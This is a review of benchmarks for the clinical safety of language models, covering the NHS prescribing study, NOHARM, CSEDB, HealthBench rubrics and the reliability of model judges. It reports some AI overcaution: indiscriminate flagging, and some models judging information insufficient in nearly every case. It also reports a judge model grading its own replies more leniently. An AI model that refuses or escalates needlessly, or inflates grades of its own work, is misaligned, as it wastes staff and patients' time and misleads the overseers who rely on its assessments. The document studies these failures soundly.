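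The records cover 2,125,549 adults. From a test set of 200,000, the researchers selected 300 patients in three groups of 100. Patients in the first group met at least one prescribing safety indicator, a rule that flags a known risk such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Patients in the second group met no indicator but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP contact. For the third group, the researchers ran the model on other patients who met no indicator, then picked 50 it had flagged and 50 it had not. They dropped 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277. Difficult cases are heavily over-represented, so the raw percentages don't describe a normal caseload.

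The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for others to download and run. It received each patient's coded record in date order, but not the free-text consultation notes. It had to decide whether the patient needed an intervention, list the issues and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then marked the output.

| What the clinician checked | Patients | Model was right |
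|---|---|---|
| Flagged a patient who needed a change (sensitivity) | 206 | 206 (100%) |
| Left alone a patient who needed none (specificity) | 71 | 59 (83.1%) |
| Identified every issue correctly | 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| Then proposed a fully correct intervention | 121 | 71 (58.7%) |

The model's output was right in every respect for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including 59 who needed no change. Among the 206 who needed a change, the model got everything right for 71 (34%). Knowing only the sensitivity would give a practice a very misleading idea of how much checking the output needs.

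Even these results may overstate the model's performance, because the clinician saw its output before judging the case. To estimate the effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. When it had first flagged a patient, it did so again in 96.4% of reruns, but when it had first cleared one, it did so again in only 62.9%. They calculate that a rerun would match the model's first result for 87.8% of patients, whereas the clinician agreed with that result for 95.7%. They treat the difference of 7.9 points as the minimum effect of seeing the output first.

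A model can agree with a clinician more often than it agrees with itself, even without any bias. For example, a model that correctly flags a patient in 80% of runs will give the same answer in two runs only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The 62.9% is still a problem, because whether the model raises a concern about a healthy prescription list depends partly on chance.

### Five kinds of failure

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

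| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Withholding a specialist's methotrexate without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug that a very frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths that make up one dose as a duplicate |
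| Wrong facts | 25 | Identifying a heart drug as an opioid |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

Normand and colleagues conclude that failures of contextual reasoning outnumber factual errors by six to one (153 to 25), and that giving models more medical knowledge would therefore not fix the main problem. The ratio depends a good deal on how the failures are sorted. The first row includes nine patients for whom the model overlooked a specific risk, such as methotrexate prescribed without folic acid, which could equally be a gap in knowledge. The researchers attribute the 30 failures about practice to "a gap in base knowledge" of British prescribing. If both groups counted as knowledge failures, the ratio would be 114 to 64, or less than two to one. Wrong drug facts would still be a small minority of the failures, so that finding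 is better supported than the six-to-one ratio.

Two of the published cases illustrate the failures in understanding clinical practice. In one, the record of a 95-year-old man listed ramipril and quinapril as active prescriptions. Both are ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure. The model warned of duplicate treatment, with a high risk of low blood pressure and kidney injury. Its pharmacology was sound, but the man had never taken the two drugs together. Quinapril was out of stock, and according to a note on the prescription, he was to take ramipril just until quinapril was available again.

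The other patient was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes. Her record showed high blood sugar and a glucose sensor but no insulin, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently to prevent a life-threatening complication. People with type 1 diabetes can't live long without insulin, so she must already have been getting it. According to the reviewing clinician, a hospital supplied it, probably for a pump, and the GP record doesn't include drugs supplied that way. A doctor who followed the advice might have prescribed a second supply.

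These errors have different remedies. The model failed to use the explanation for the ramipril, which was in the record. The other record did not show where the insulin came from, so a correct answer required knowledge of how GP records are compiled, or at least the inference that a patient without insulin would not be attending routine monitoring. A hospital could solve the second problem by linking the two sets of records, but that would not help a model that fails to use information already in the record.

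Including local practice in the prompt did not always prevent errors either. Although the prompt explained that duplicate prescriptions are often a deliberate way to reach a dose that no single tablet provides, the model recommended stopping one of the two ramipril strengths that made up a woman's intended 3.75 mg dose.

Other parts of the prompt probably encouraged mistakes. The prompt required specific, decisive actions and ruled out answers such as referring the patient to a specialist without saying what should happen. The model also had only one attempt and could not ask questions. In 54 of the 178 failures, it acted when it should first have gathered information. PSEBench is a fairer test of information seeking because it lets a model ask questions.

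A clinician also rated how much harm each faulty recommendation would cause if someone followed it without checking. About 48% would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One recommendation, to stop a heart drug immediately without finding out why the patient took it, could cause severe harm. Normand and colleagues caution that changes to long-term medicines may offer fewer opportunities for severe harm than emergency care does.

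Six configurations of four models were scored automatically on the same test. The best scored 0.459 out of 1, and MedGemma, the medical model that almost never asked a question in PSEBench, scored 0.239. The general model it is based on scored 0.196, so medical training helped on this test, though much less than using a stronger general model. None of the four was among the largest models available in 2025, and the strongest current models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

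### How NOHARM measures harm

In the NHS study, one clinician marked the model's output. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead had specialists rate a long list of possible actions for each case in advance, so that the same ratings could score any model. The results here come from the team's 2026 revision of the benchmark.

Its 100 cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice. Ten cases come from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. Physicians changed incidental details to protect patients' identities. In 61% of cases, specialists made small changes to the recommendations or supplied missing facts. The cases are therefore more realistic than exam questions but tidier than the original messages. Each case also has ten variants that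 add or change details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on the variants.

To build the lists, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case, then merged similar ones into 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action independently from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | When it counts as an error |
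|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | Appropriate; leaving it out would do mild, moderate or severe harm | The model omits it |
| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | Never |
| 3, 2, 1 | Inappropriate; doing it would cause mild, moderate or severe harm | The model recommends it |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. On actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the physicians' ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. This is good evidence that they agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on severity, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm.

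The main score is an F1 that gives mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, and omitting them would be a mild, a moderate and a severe error respectively. A model that recommends only the first two covers two-thirds of the actions, but its weighted recall is (1 + 8) / (1 + 8 + 24), or 27%. With perfect precision, its F1 would be 0.43. The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of models was stable under them, so the weights don't mean that one severe error does as much harm to patients as 24 mild ones.

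### Severe harm and errors of omission

The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates and did not differ significantly from one another. For comparison, the researchers scored a plan of doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

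A plan that recommends nothing can only err by omission, so its 37% severe error rate is also the share of cases in which a severe omission was possible. In the other 63%, a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. The worst model's 24.6% is much closer to the result of giving no advice than it first appears, and the best tool's 2.9% is a real achievement.

Two models gave conflicting advice on one published case. A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised that it was reasonable to give the next infusion more slowly, after preventive drugs.

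Harmful recommendations like Gemini's were the exception. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, in which a model left out something the patient needed. Omissions are hard to catch because every line of an incomplete plan may be correct. The grading probably inflates their number somewhat, since the model judge often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians would not expect a consultant's reply to cover.

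An earlier version of the benchmark gave different figures, which still circulate. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* (2026), the best of 31 models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40. Up to 22.2% of cases contained at least one severe error. A model can make several severe errors in one case, so 40 errors per 100 cases does not mean 40% of patients were at risk.

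Exam results would not have predicted this ranking. Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models beat two clinical tools on licensing questions and on HealthBench, while the clinical tools came first on NOHARM. The products and versions may differ, but the tests also measure different things. Asking for a complete plan raised the general models' NOHARM scores and lowered those of the clinical tools, perhaps because their developers had already built in similar instructions. NOHARM therefore partly measures whether a model gives a thorough answer without being asked, which a four-option exam question can't measure.

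Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. Physicians scored higher when they could use GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional references, but lower than many models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that the assistant had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either achieved separately, because the physicians and the assistant tended to omit different things. A physician who reviews a model's plan can fill some of its gaps, but may discard parts that the patient needed.

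### The opposite error

A test that penalizes omissions gives developers a reason to make models recommend more of everything. Over-escalation means recommending more urgent or intensive care than the patient needs, as the NHS model did when it recommended insulin. It can harm the patient directly and also takes up staff time and appointments.

The NHS results suggest how large that burden could be. Normand and colleagues estimate that the model would flag 46.3% of patients who met none of the safety indicators. A practice with 10,000 such adults would get about 4,600 flags. The clinician agreed with 90% of the flags reviewed in that group, so either thousands of the practice's patients need a change to their medicines or the clinician agreed too readily. It is possible that thousands do need a change, but no practice could act on so many flags at once.

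Models can also be too cautious by always asking for more information. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)*, from a test of diagnostic safety, list how often models judged the information insufficient. GPT-5.2 did so in 97.2% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in all of them and Gemini 3 Pro in about half. Further tests may have been sensible in many of these cases, but a warning that appears every time can't help staff decide which patients to see first.

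NOHARM lowers a model's precision for harmful recommendations and, to a lesser extent, for uncertain ones. However, its raters considered only medical harm to the patient in the case and ignored costs and effects on the wider system. A hospital has to consider other patients too, since an unnecessary referral might do one patient no harm but lengthen the wait for someone who needs the appointment more.

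### CSEDB and the company behind its top model

CSEDB, the benchmark behind the low safety scores in Gong's review, also weights errors by severity. In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, which covers areas such as diagnosis and follow-up. MedGPT scored highest on both, with 86.1% on effectiveness. The other five models averaged about 47% on safety.

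MedGPT is made by Medlinker, a company in Beijing. The preprint *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) lists Medlinker as the employer of nine of its 38 authors, including the first, so people at the company that built the winning model also helped design the test. The result could still be correct, and MedGPT kept its lead when professional translators put a sample of the Chinese questions into English. But a buyer should want an independent group to repeat the test.

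The preprint also breaks the scores down by criterion. Four safety criteria and one effectiveness criterion, follow-up, show how much the models varied:

| Model | Life-threatening symptoms | Dose calculation | Lethal drug interactions | Severe allergies | Follow-up plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
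| Qwen3-235B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Claude's scores are hard to believe as a measure of medical ability, because a model that recognised life-threatening symptoms only 6% of the time would have done badly on almost every other medical test. The format or length of its answers, or the way the researchers ran it, seems a more likely explanation. Its results also lower the averages that other papers quote.

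The researchers conclude that safety lags behind effectiveness in general-purpose models, and that performance drops by 13.3% on high-risk questions. The scoring could account for some of both differences. In their list, 15 of the 17 safety criteria are all-or-nothing, while 10 of the 13 effectiveness criteria allow partial credit. (The paper's text gives different counts, but safety still has the larger share of all-or-nothing criteria.) Every criterion in the two highest risk levels is all-or-nothing. A model that gave equally good, partly correct answers throughout would therefore score lower on safety and on high-risk questions. Strict marking makes sense when an error could kill someone, but it means that readers can't tell from the two averages which skill is weaker.

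### Models that outscored Kenyan clinicians

A low absolute score is compatible with doing better than people. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five models with 51 Kenyan medical graduates on 507 written cases. Kenyan nurses had written the cases from their own work. Six experienced family physicians, working in pairs and without being told who had written each answer, rated it from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Higher is better throughout:

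| Quality rated | Clinicians | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Fits medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Omits little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains little unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

These large differences are in the same direction as the physician results in NOHARM. The models did well even on regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, where o3 averaged 4.86 and the clinicians 4.33. This is the best evidence against a general claim that models can't adapt advice to a local setting.

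However, the clinicians and the models did not have the same task. The clinicians wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. The clinicians' median answer was 100 words long, against 377 to 1,015 for the models. Longer answers have more room for warnings and follow-up, so they are likely to omit less, though a busy nurse might prefer a shorter one. The raters could also easily have guessed from an answer's length whether a clinician or a model wrote it.

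The raters also often disagreed. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 on the clinicians' answers and fell as low as −0.10 for one model. The lead on guidelines is probably too wide to be explained by noise alone, but small differences between models mean little.

The NHS and Kenyan results are easier to reconcile given what the models had to read. In Kenya, a nurse had examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and asked a question. The NHS model received a raw record (the average patient in the database had about 1,000 entries) and had to work out which entries were current and what was missing. A model could answer a clinician's question very well and still misread a prescription list. Neither study followed what happened to patients, though researchers have done so for live use in Nairobi clinics.

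### How much of this is systems reasoning

These tests provide a lot of evidence about models' clinical judgement. The better models write more complete plans than many generalists do, their most serious errors are usually omissions, and they become less reliable when they have to interpret a messy record. A hospital could not tell from these results whether a model could explain the heparin overdose.

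Some of the criteria overlap with systems-based practice, which includes coordinating care. A model fails to coordinate care if it arranges no follow-up or stops a specialist's drug without calling the specialist. Follow-up was among the weaker effectiveness criteria for every model in CSEDB, and many of the omissions in NOHARM involved follow-up. But a model can learn to end every plan with "review in two weeks" without any information about whether the clinic has appointments then.

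The clearest direct evidence comes from the 30 NHS failures about practice, but it is limited. Most of these failures concerned duplicate prescriptions, and only 11 concerned how care works more broadly, such as who supplies a drug or whether a patient is taking it. Those 11 were 6% of all the failures, which came from one model in one region and were judged by one clinician. They show that such errors happen, but not how often they would happen with a better model or a fuller record.

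Even these cases do not test systems-based patient safety reasoning. The right advice for the 95-year-old man was to leave his prescriptions alone, and a model that gave it would have earned full marks. But his record would still have listed two drugs as active when he was taking only one, and the next doctor or piece of software to read it could make the same mistake. This error in the record is a latent condition, as is the omission of a patient's insulin from a GP record. To test whether a model can recognise such conditions, researchers could keep the same cases and also ask what about the record made the error likely and what the practice should change.

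## Who grades the answers, and how reliably

When a model explains why a nurse picked up the wrong vial, it writes free text, which can't be marked with an answer key. Researchers score such answers in three ways. Experts can read each answer and rate its quality, as the medical physicists did in the radiotherapy test. Clinicians can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a grader then checks the answer against each criterion. A second language model, called a model judge, can also do the grading, with or without a rubric.

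Expert ratings are flexible, but a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show what the answer left out, and expert time is expensive. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries. It also describes a project in which a model judge graded a summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. Large benchmarks such as HealthBench therefore combine a rubric with a model judge.

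### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, report that 262 physicians helped to build HealthBench and that its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. An answer that meets a negative criterion, for example by giving harmful advice, loses points. The score for a conversation is

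score = points earned / sum of all positive points

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) lists the qualities HealthBench rewards, including accuracy, completeness, communication and awareness of context. None of these is about how a hospital's organisation allowed harm, but the same rubric format could score an answer about the heparin case.

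Suppose a model reads an account of the overdose and must say why it happened and what the ward should do tonight. One answer covers a lot of ground, and another concentrates on the drawer and the display. A safety specialist has written nine criteria and given each a weight for how much harm could follow if an answer missed it:

| Criterion | Weight | Broad answer | Focused answer |
|---|---|---|---|
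| States that the nurse used the stronger vial | 1 | Met | Met |
| Mentions that the vials look alike | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the one-minute handover | 2 | Met | – |
| Suggests reminding staff to check strengths | 1 | Met | – |
| Suggests support for the night nurse | 1 | Met | – |
| Uses clear headings | 1 | Met | – |
| Explains how the shared drawer and the display in millilitres combined | 6 | – | Met |
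| Asks whether other patients have had doses from the stronger vials | 8 | – | Met |
| Tells the ward to take the stronger vials out of the drawer tonight | 10 | – | Met |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **6/9 = 67%** | **5/9 = 56%** |
| **Score weighted for severity** | | **8/32 = 25%** | **27/32 = 84%** |

The broad answer scores higher than the focused one with equal weights, but much lower with severity weights. Another specialist would probably choose different weights, but the focused answer still scores higher as long as the three criteria that only it meets are together worth more than the four that only the broad answer meets.

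Even with weights, an answer that met every criterion except the last would score 22/32, or 69%, although it would leave the stronger vials in the drawer for the next dose. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend safety caps, which limit the total score when an answer misses something critical. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) instead has case authors list the critical errors before anyone sees an answer, and assessors report any such error separately from the score. An answer with no flagged error could still be unsafe, since the case authors may not have thought of every dangerous mistake.

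### Severity weights in published tests

Ismail and colleagues tested three models on five difficult clinical scenarios with 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones, a pattern the researchers call an inversion of clinical priority.

That description is too strong. Only ten criteria had a weight of 1, and the models did about as badly on weights 3 and 4 as on weight 5. The models therefore passed a few easy items and struggled with everything else. The obstetric scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Without it, the share of critical criteria that no model met falls from 51% to 31%.

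The severity weights made little difference to the scores. With all 184 criteria pooled, the three models score 33%, 36% and 45% with equal weights and 31%, 34% and 43% with severity weights, in the same order. More than half the criteria had the top weight, so the weighting was close to equal and could hardly separate critical failures from the rest.

*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) labels failures by severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Each of its 44 invented cases pairs a prompt that leaves out important facts with an unsafe output and a clinician's description of what went wrong. Level 1 is awkward wording with little clinical risk, level 3 is an answer that could mislead because key facts are missing, and level 5 is an answer that gives or implies unsafe advice or false reassurance. Most cases also have one of six "safety gate" labels, such as a missed urgent escalation or an unsafe change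 of dose.

Seven cases are at level 3, 14 at level 4 and 23 at level 5, so the lower end of the scale is unused. One clinician, Ozkan, reviewed every case, so nobody knows whether a second clinician would assign the same levels. Ozkan doesn't define the label "workflow mismatch", which is applied to eight cases, so its relevance to systems reasoning is unclear, and none of the six gates concerns the organisation of care. The benchmark doesn't rank models, and for now it is more useful for its vocabulary for describing failures than as a test.

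### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting a grader, researchers usually compare its decisions with someone else's. The simplest measure is the percentage on which the two agree, but this can be high by chance when most answers deserve the same mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. Suppose a clinician and a model judge each decide whether 100 answers to the heparin case meet one criterion:

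| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: met | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Clinician: not met | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the clinician agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would mark "met" in 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of cases and "not met" in 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so *p*ₑ is 0.78. Kappa is therefore 0.07/0.22, or 0.32. A judge that marked every answer as met would also agree with the clinician 85% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

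The second row of the table matters most for safety. The clinician failed 15 answers, and the judge passed ten of them. Neither the 85% nor the kappa shows this directly, so a study should also report how many of the answers that clinicians failed were passed by the judge.

Ismail and colleagues report only raw agreement, which was 93–95% between three model judges and the clinicians. The clinicians marked 38% of criteria as met. If the judges did so at about the same rate, kappa would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89, which is very high. However, the clinicians had reconsidered any label that at least two judges disputed, so their final labels may have moved towards the judges'.

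### How closely model judges match clinicians

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used model judges. In the ten studies whose kappas they compare, agreement with experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. That is encouraging, but many of the tasks were narrower than grading an incident analysis, and measured agreement can depend on how many experts the judge has to match. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

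HealthBench provides the largest comparison of model judges with physicians, with 60,896 physician judgements on its 34 shared "consensus" criteria. Its standard judge, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge can't do well on this measure by passing everything, and random marking would score about 0.5. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured 0.698 for another model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians scored against one another. The judges therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, though that agreement is modest.

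Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench's gradings. They disagreed on 28% when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on about 13% when it had neither problem. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, as physicians also disagreed on 13% of the gradings where it was present. Early accounts of incidents nearly always lack context, so graders will probably disagree more about systems reasoning than about ordinary medical advice.

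Afrasyab (2026) tested this kind of grading in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. Afrasyab deleted the latter half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, qualify its advice or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies, and two independent clinicians graded 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each one.

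The four judges each accepted between 66% and 84% of those 50 replies, while one clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.47), so how lenient the judges appear depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. The judges unanimously accepted 31 replies, of which the stricter clinician rejected eight and the other rejected five.

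In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose calling in a person when automated evaluators disagree. This is sensible, but it would have missed those replies because the judges all agreed. A hospital using this rule would also need to check a sample of the answers its judges agreed on.

Model judges may also be least reliable on the criteria that matter most for safety. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five open models graded answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched clinicians' labels 99% of the time on grammar and 98% on scientific consensus, but only 68% on missing content and 70% on the extent of possible harm. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

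Clegg and colleagues explain that omissions are hard to grade because a judge needs the full record and has to know what the summary is for. For example, bleomycin, a cancer drug, can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for years. A summary that left out this treatment might do no harm in most clinics but could contribute to a death if an anaesthetist relied on it. Similarly, in the heparin case, a judge given the answer without a rubric can't easily tell that the answer should have asked about other patients.

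### Known biases of model judges

A model judge may prefer whichever of two answers comes first, reward length or fluent writing, or give higher marks to models from its own developer. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them overconfident on average. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of other models' replies. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimates that about ten percentage points of the difference are linked to GPT-5.5 grading itself, though with 50 prompts this could be chance.

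Stronger judges are less biased by the order of the answers, but they still show this bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of two answers, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7%. Repeating the same comparison with the same judge doesn't reveal the bias because, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent.

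Order doesn't matter when a judge checks one answer at a time against a rubric, but length still does, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. A long answer on the heparin case might mention the drawer, the display, staffing, training and lighting without working out which mattered. The rubric above guards against this by requiring an explanation of how two of the conditions combined.

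Li and colleagues list several remedies, including randomising the order of answers, hiding which model wrote them and controlling for length. Researchers can also use several judges, but this helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Changing the judge can change the scores too. *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus criteria, so no single correction makes the two judges' scores comparable. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 as a judge marked fewer criteria as met than a judge aligned with physicians did, for all 11 models compared. A hospital that compares HealthBench scores from two papers should first check that both used the same judge.

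### Does MedPI score systems-based practice?

MedPI is the benchmark that comes closest to grading models on the competencies of residents. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) had nine models act as the doctor in 7,097 text conversations with 366 simulated patients. Gemini 2.5 models served as judges. For each category of skills, the judges first wrote a simulated committee discussion, then scored each dimension from 1 to 4. The 105 dimensions are based partly on ACGME's standards for residents.

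None of the dimensions is called systems-based practice, but four cover parts of it:

- "System coordination" concerns whether the model considers coordination between health care roles or services.
- "Resources awareness" concerns whether it suggests suitable services and support.
- "Continuity" covers follow-up and longer-term planning.
- "Healthcare system integration" covers workflow, use of resources and coordination of care.

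These match ACGME's requirements on coordinating care and weighing resources. None of the four dimensions matches the two requirements on system errors and safety events, so a model could get top marks on all four without having to explain an incident.

The paper plots results for every dimension, but its text gives no figures for these four. None of them is listed among any model's lowest scores. OpenAI's models had the highest averages in the broad group that contains all four, as they did in every group except communication. Those averages are a weak measure of how well the models handle coordination, because the group also includes dimensions such as prevention and the patient's social circumstances.

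The setting also limits these scores. The model talks to one patient, typically for about 13 messages, and can't call a colleague or update a record. It can earn credit for coordination by recommending a referral, but the evaluation doesn't test whether it would send the right information to the right clinic. Fajardo and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how well the judges agree with medical experts across the 105 dimensions. One of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family as the judges.

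### What a valid test would need

A valid test of systems-based patient safety reasoning would have to cover causes, unknowns and remedies, not just one of them. It would need a reference standard that other specialists could accept, cases with missing facts, and penalties that depend on severity. There should also be evidence that models with higher scores behave better at work. Existing tests meet some of the first four needs:

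| Test | Systems reasoning covered | Reference standard | Missing facts | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exams | A few questions | Fixed answer key | Rarely | No |
| PSEBench | Whether to report an event | Written from the law; experts agreed with 87 of 90 labels | Yes | No |
| Radiotherapy root cause test | Causes and actions | One expert panel's analyses | No | No |
| NOHARM | Mostly follow-up | Three physicians rated each action | No | Yes |
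| HealthBench | Very little | Physicians' criteria; graders often split | In some conversations | Yes |
| MedPI | Coordination of care | Model judges, not validated against experts | Yes | No |
| MedFailBench | Unclear | One clinician | Yes | Labels only |

The reference standard is the hardest of these to get right. A hospital's own investigation makes a poor standard because many investigations stop early and recommend weak actions. Adapting NOHARM's method would probably work better. Researchers could collect possible causes and actions for each incident from several models and investigators, then have at least three safety specialists independently rate each cause and action. They should publish the specialists' kappa and exclude items on which the specialists disagree, so that a model doesn't lose marks for an answer that a credible minority supports.

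Physicians disagree most when context is missing, so answers to prompts with missing facts are harder to grade. PSEBench avoids much of this problem because its developers chose which fact to remove. Afrasyab's automatic deletion was less precise. Of the 33 distinct prompts behind the clinician-graded replies, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. In a test based on the heparin case, researchers could withhold the fact that the drawer held two strengths and credit a model that asked how the ward stored its vials.

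None of the tests in the table comes with evidence that a model's score predicts how it will perform at work. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy on exam questions only weakly predicted its accuracy on real cases. To check a systems test, researchers could give the same models several months of new incident reports, keep the models' answers from the staff handling the incidents, and later compare those answers with what investigators on the wards had confirmed. A hospital would have reason to choose between models by that test only if the models with the best scores also found more of the confirmed causes and asked for more of the facts that turned out to matter.

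## What the results justify in clinical work

No test score can show that a model is safe in general, because the risk depends on the job a hospital gives it. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that an evaluation should show that a system is good enough for a defined purpose. They sort uses into four levels: explaining medical terms, extracting and summarising records, recommending decisions, and preparing actions that a person must approve. Problems at each level carry over to the next, so a model that leaves drugs out of a summary may also overlook them when it recommends treatment. On this scale, exam questions are an easy way to check knowledge for the two lowest levels.

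In safety work, a model could draft documents for a person who checks everything, flag cases for review, or act alone. The scale does not cover acting alone, because even at its highest level a person still approves each action.

| Role | What the model might do after the heparin overdose | Who could catch its error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write a first version of the root cause analysis | The investigator who edits it |
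| Flagging | Mark the incident report as possibly reportable | A safety specialist if the flag is wrong; perhaps nobody if the flag is missing |
| Acting alone | Close the report, or change how the software displays doses | Nobody, until something else goes wrong |

### Drafting for a person who checks everything

In the radiotherapy test, physicists judged most of the models' root causes correct, but many of the analyses contained hallucinations. Such an analysis could still save time as a draft if the investigator removed the errors and added what was missing. The test didn't include this editing, and no published trial appears to have compared investigators who edit a model's root cause analysis with investigators who write their own.

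The closest evidence comes from discharge documents, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital either to write these documents themselves or to edit drafts from a small Google model. Seventeen doctors completed the task, which used six invented patients. Specialists then rated each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been written:

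| | Doctor edited the draft | Doctor alone | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Editing improved the drafts, and the edited documents scored higher than documents that doctors wrote alone. In the main analysis, however, only the difference for referrals was statistically significant. Editing did not clearly save time. Only one specialist rated each case, and the doctors' own department had helped to develop the tool, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

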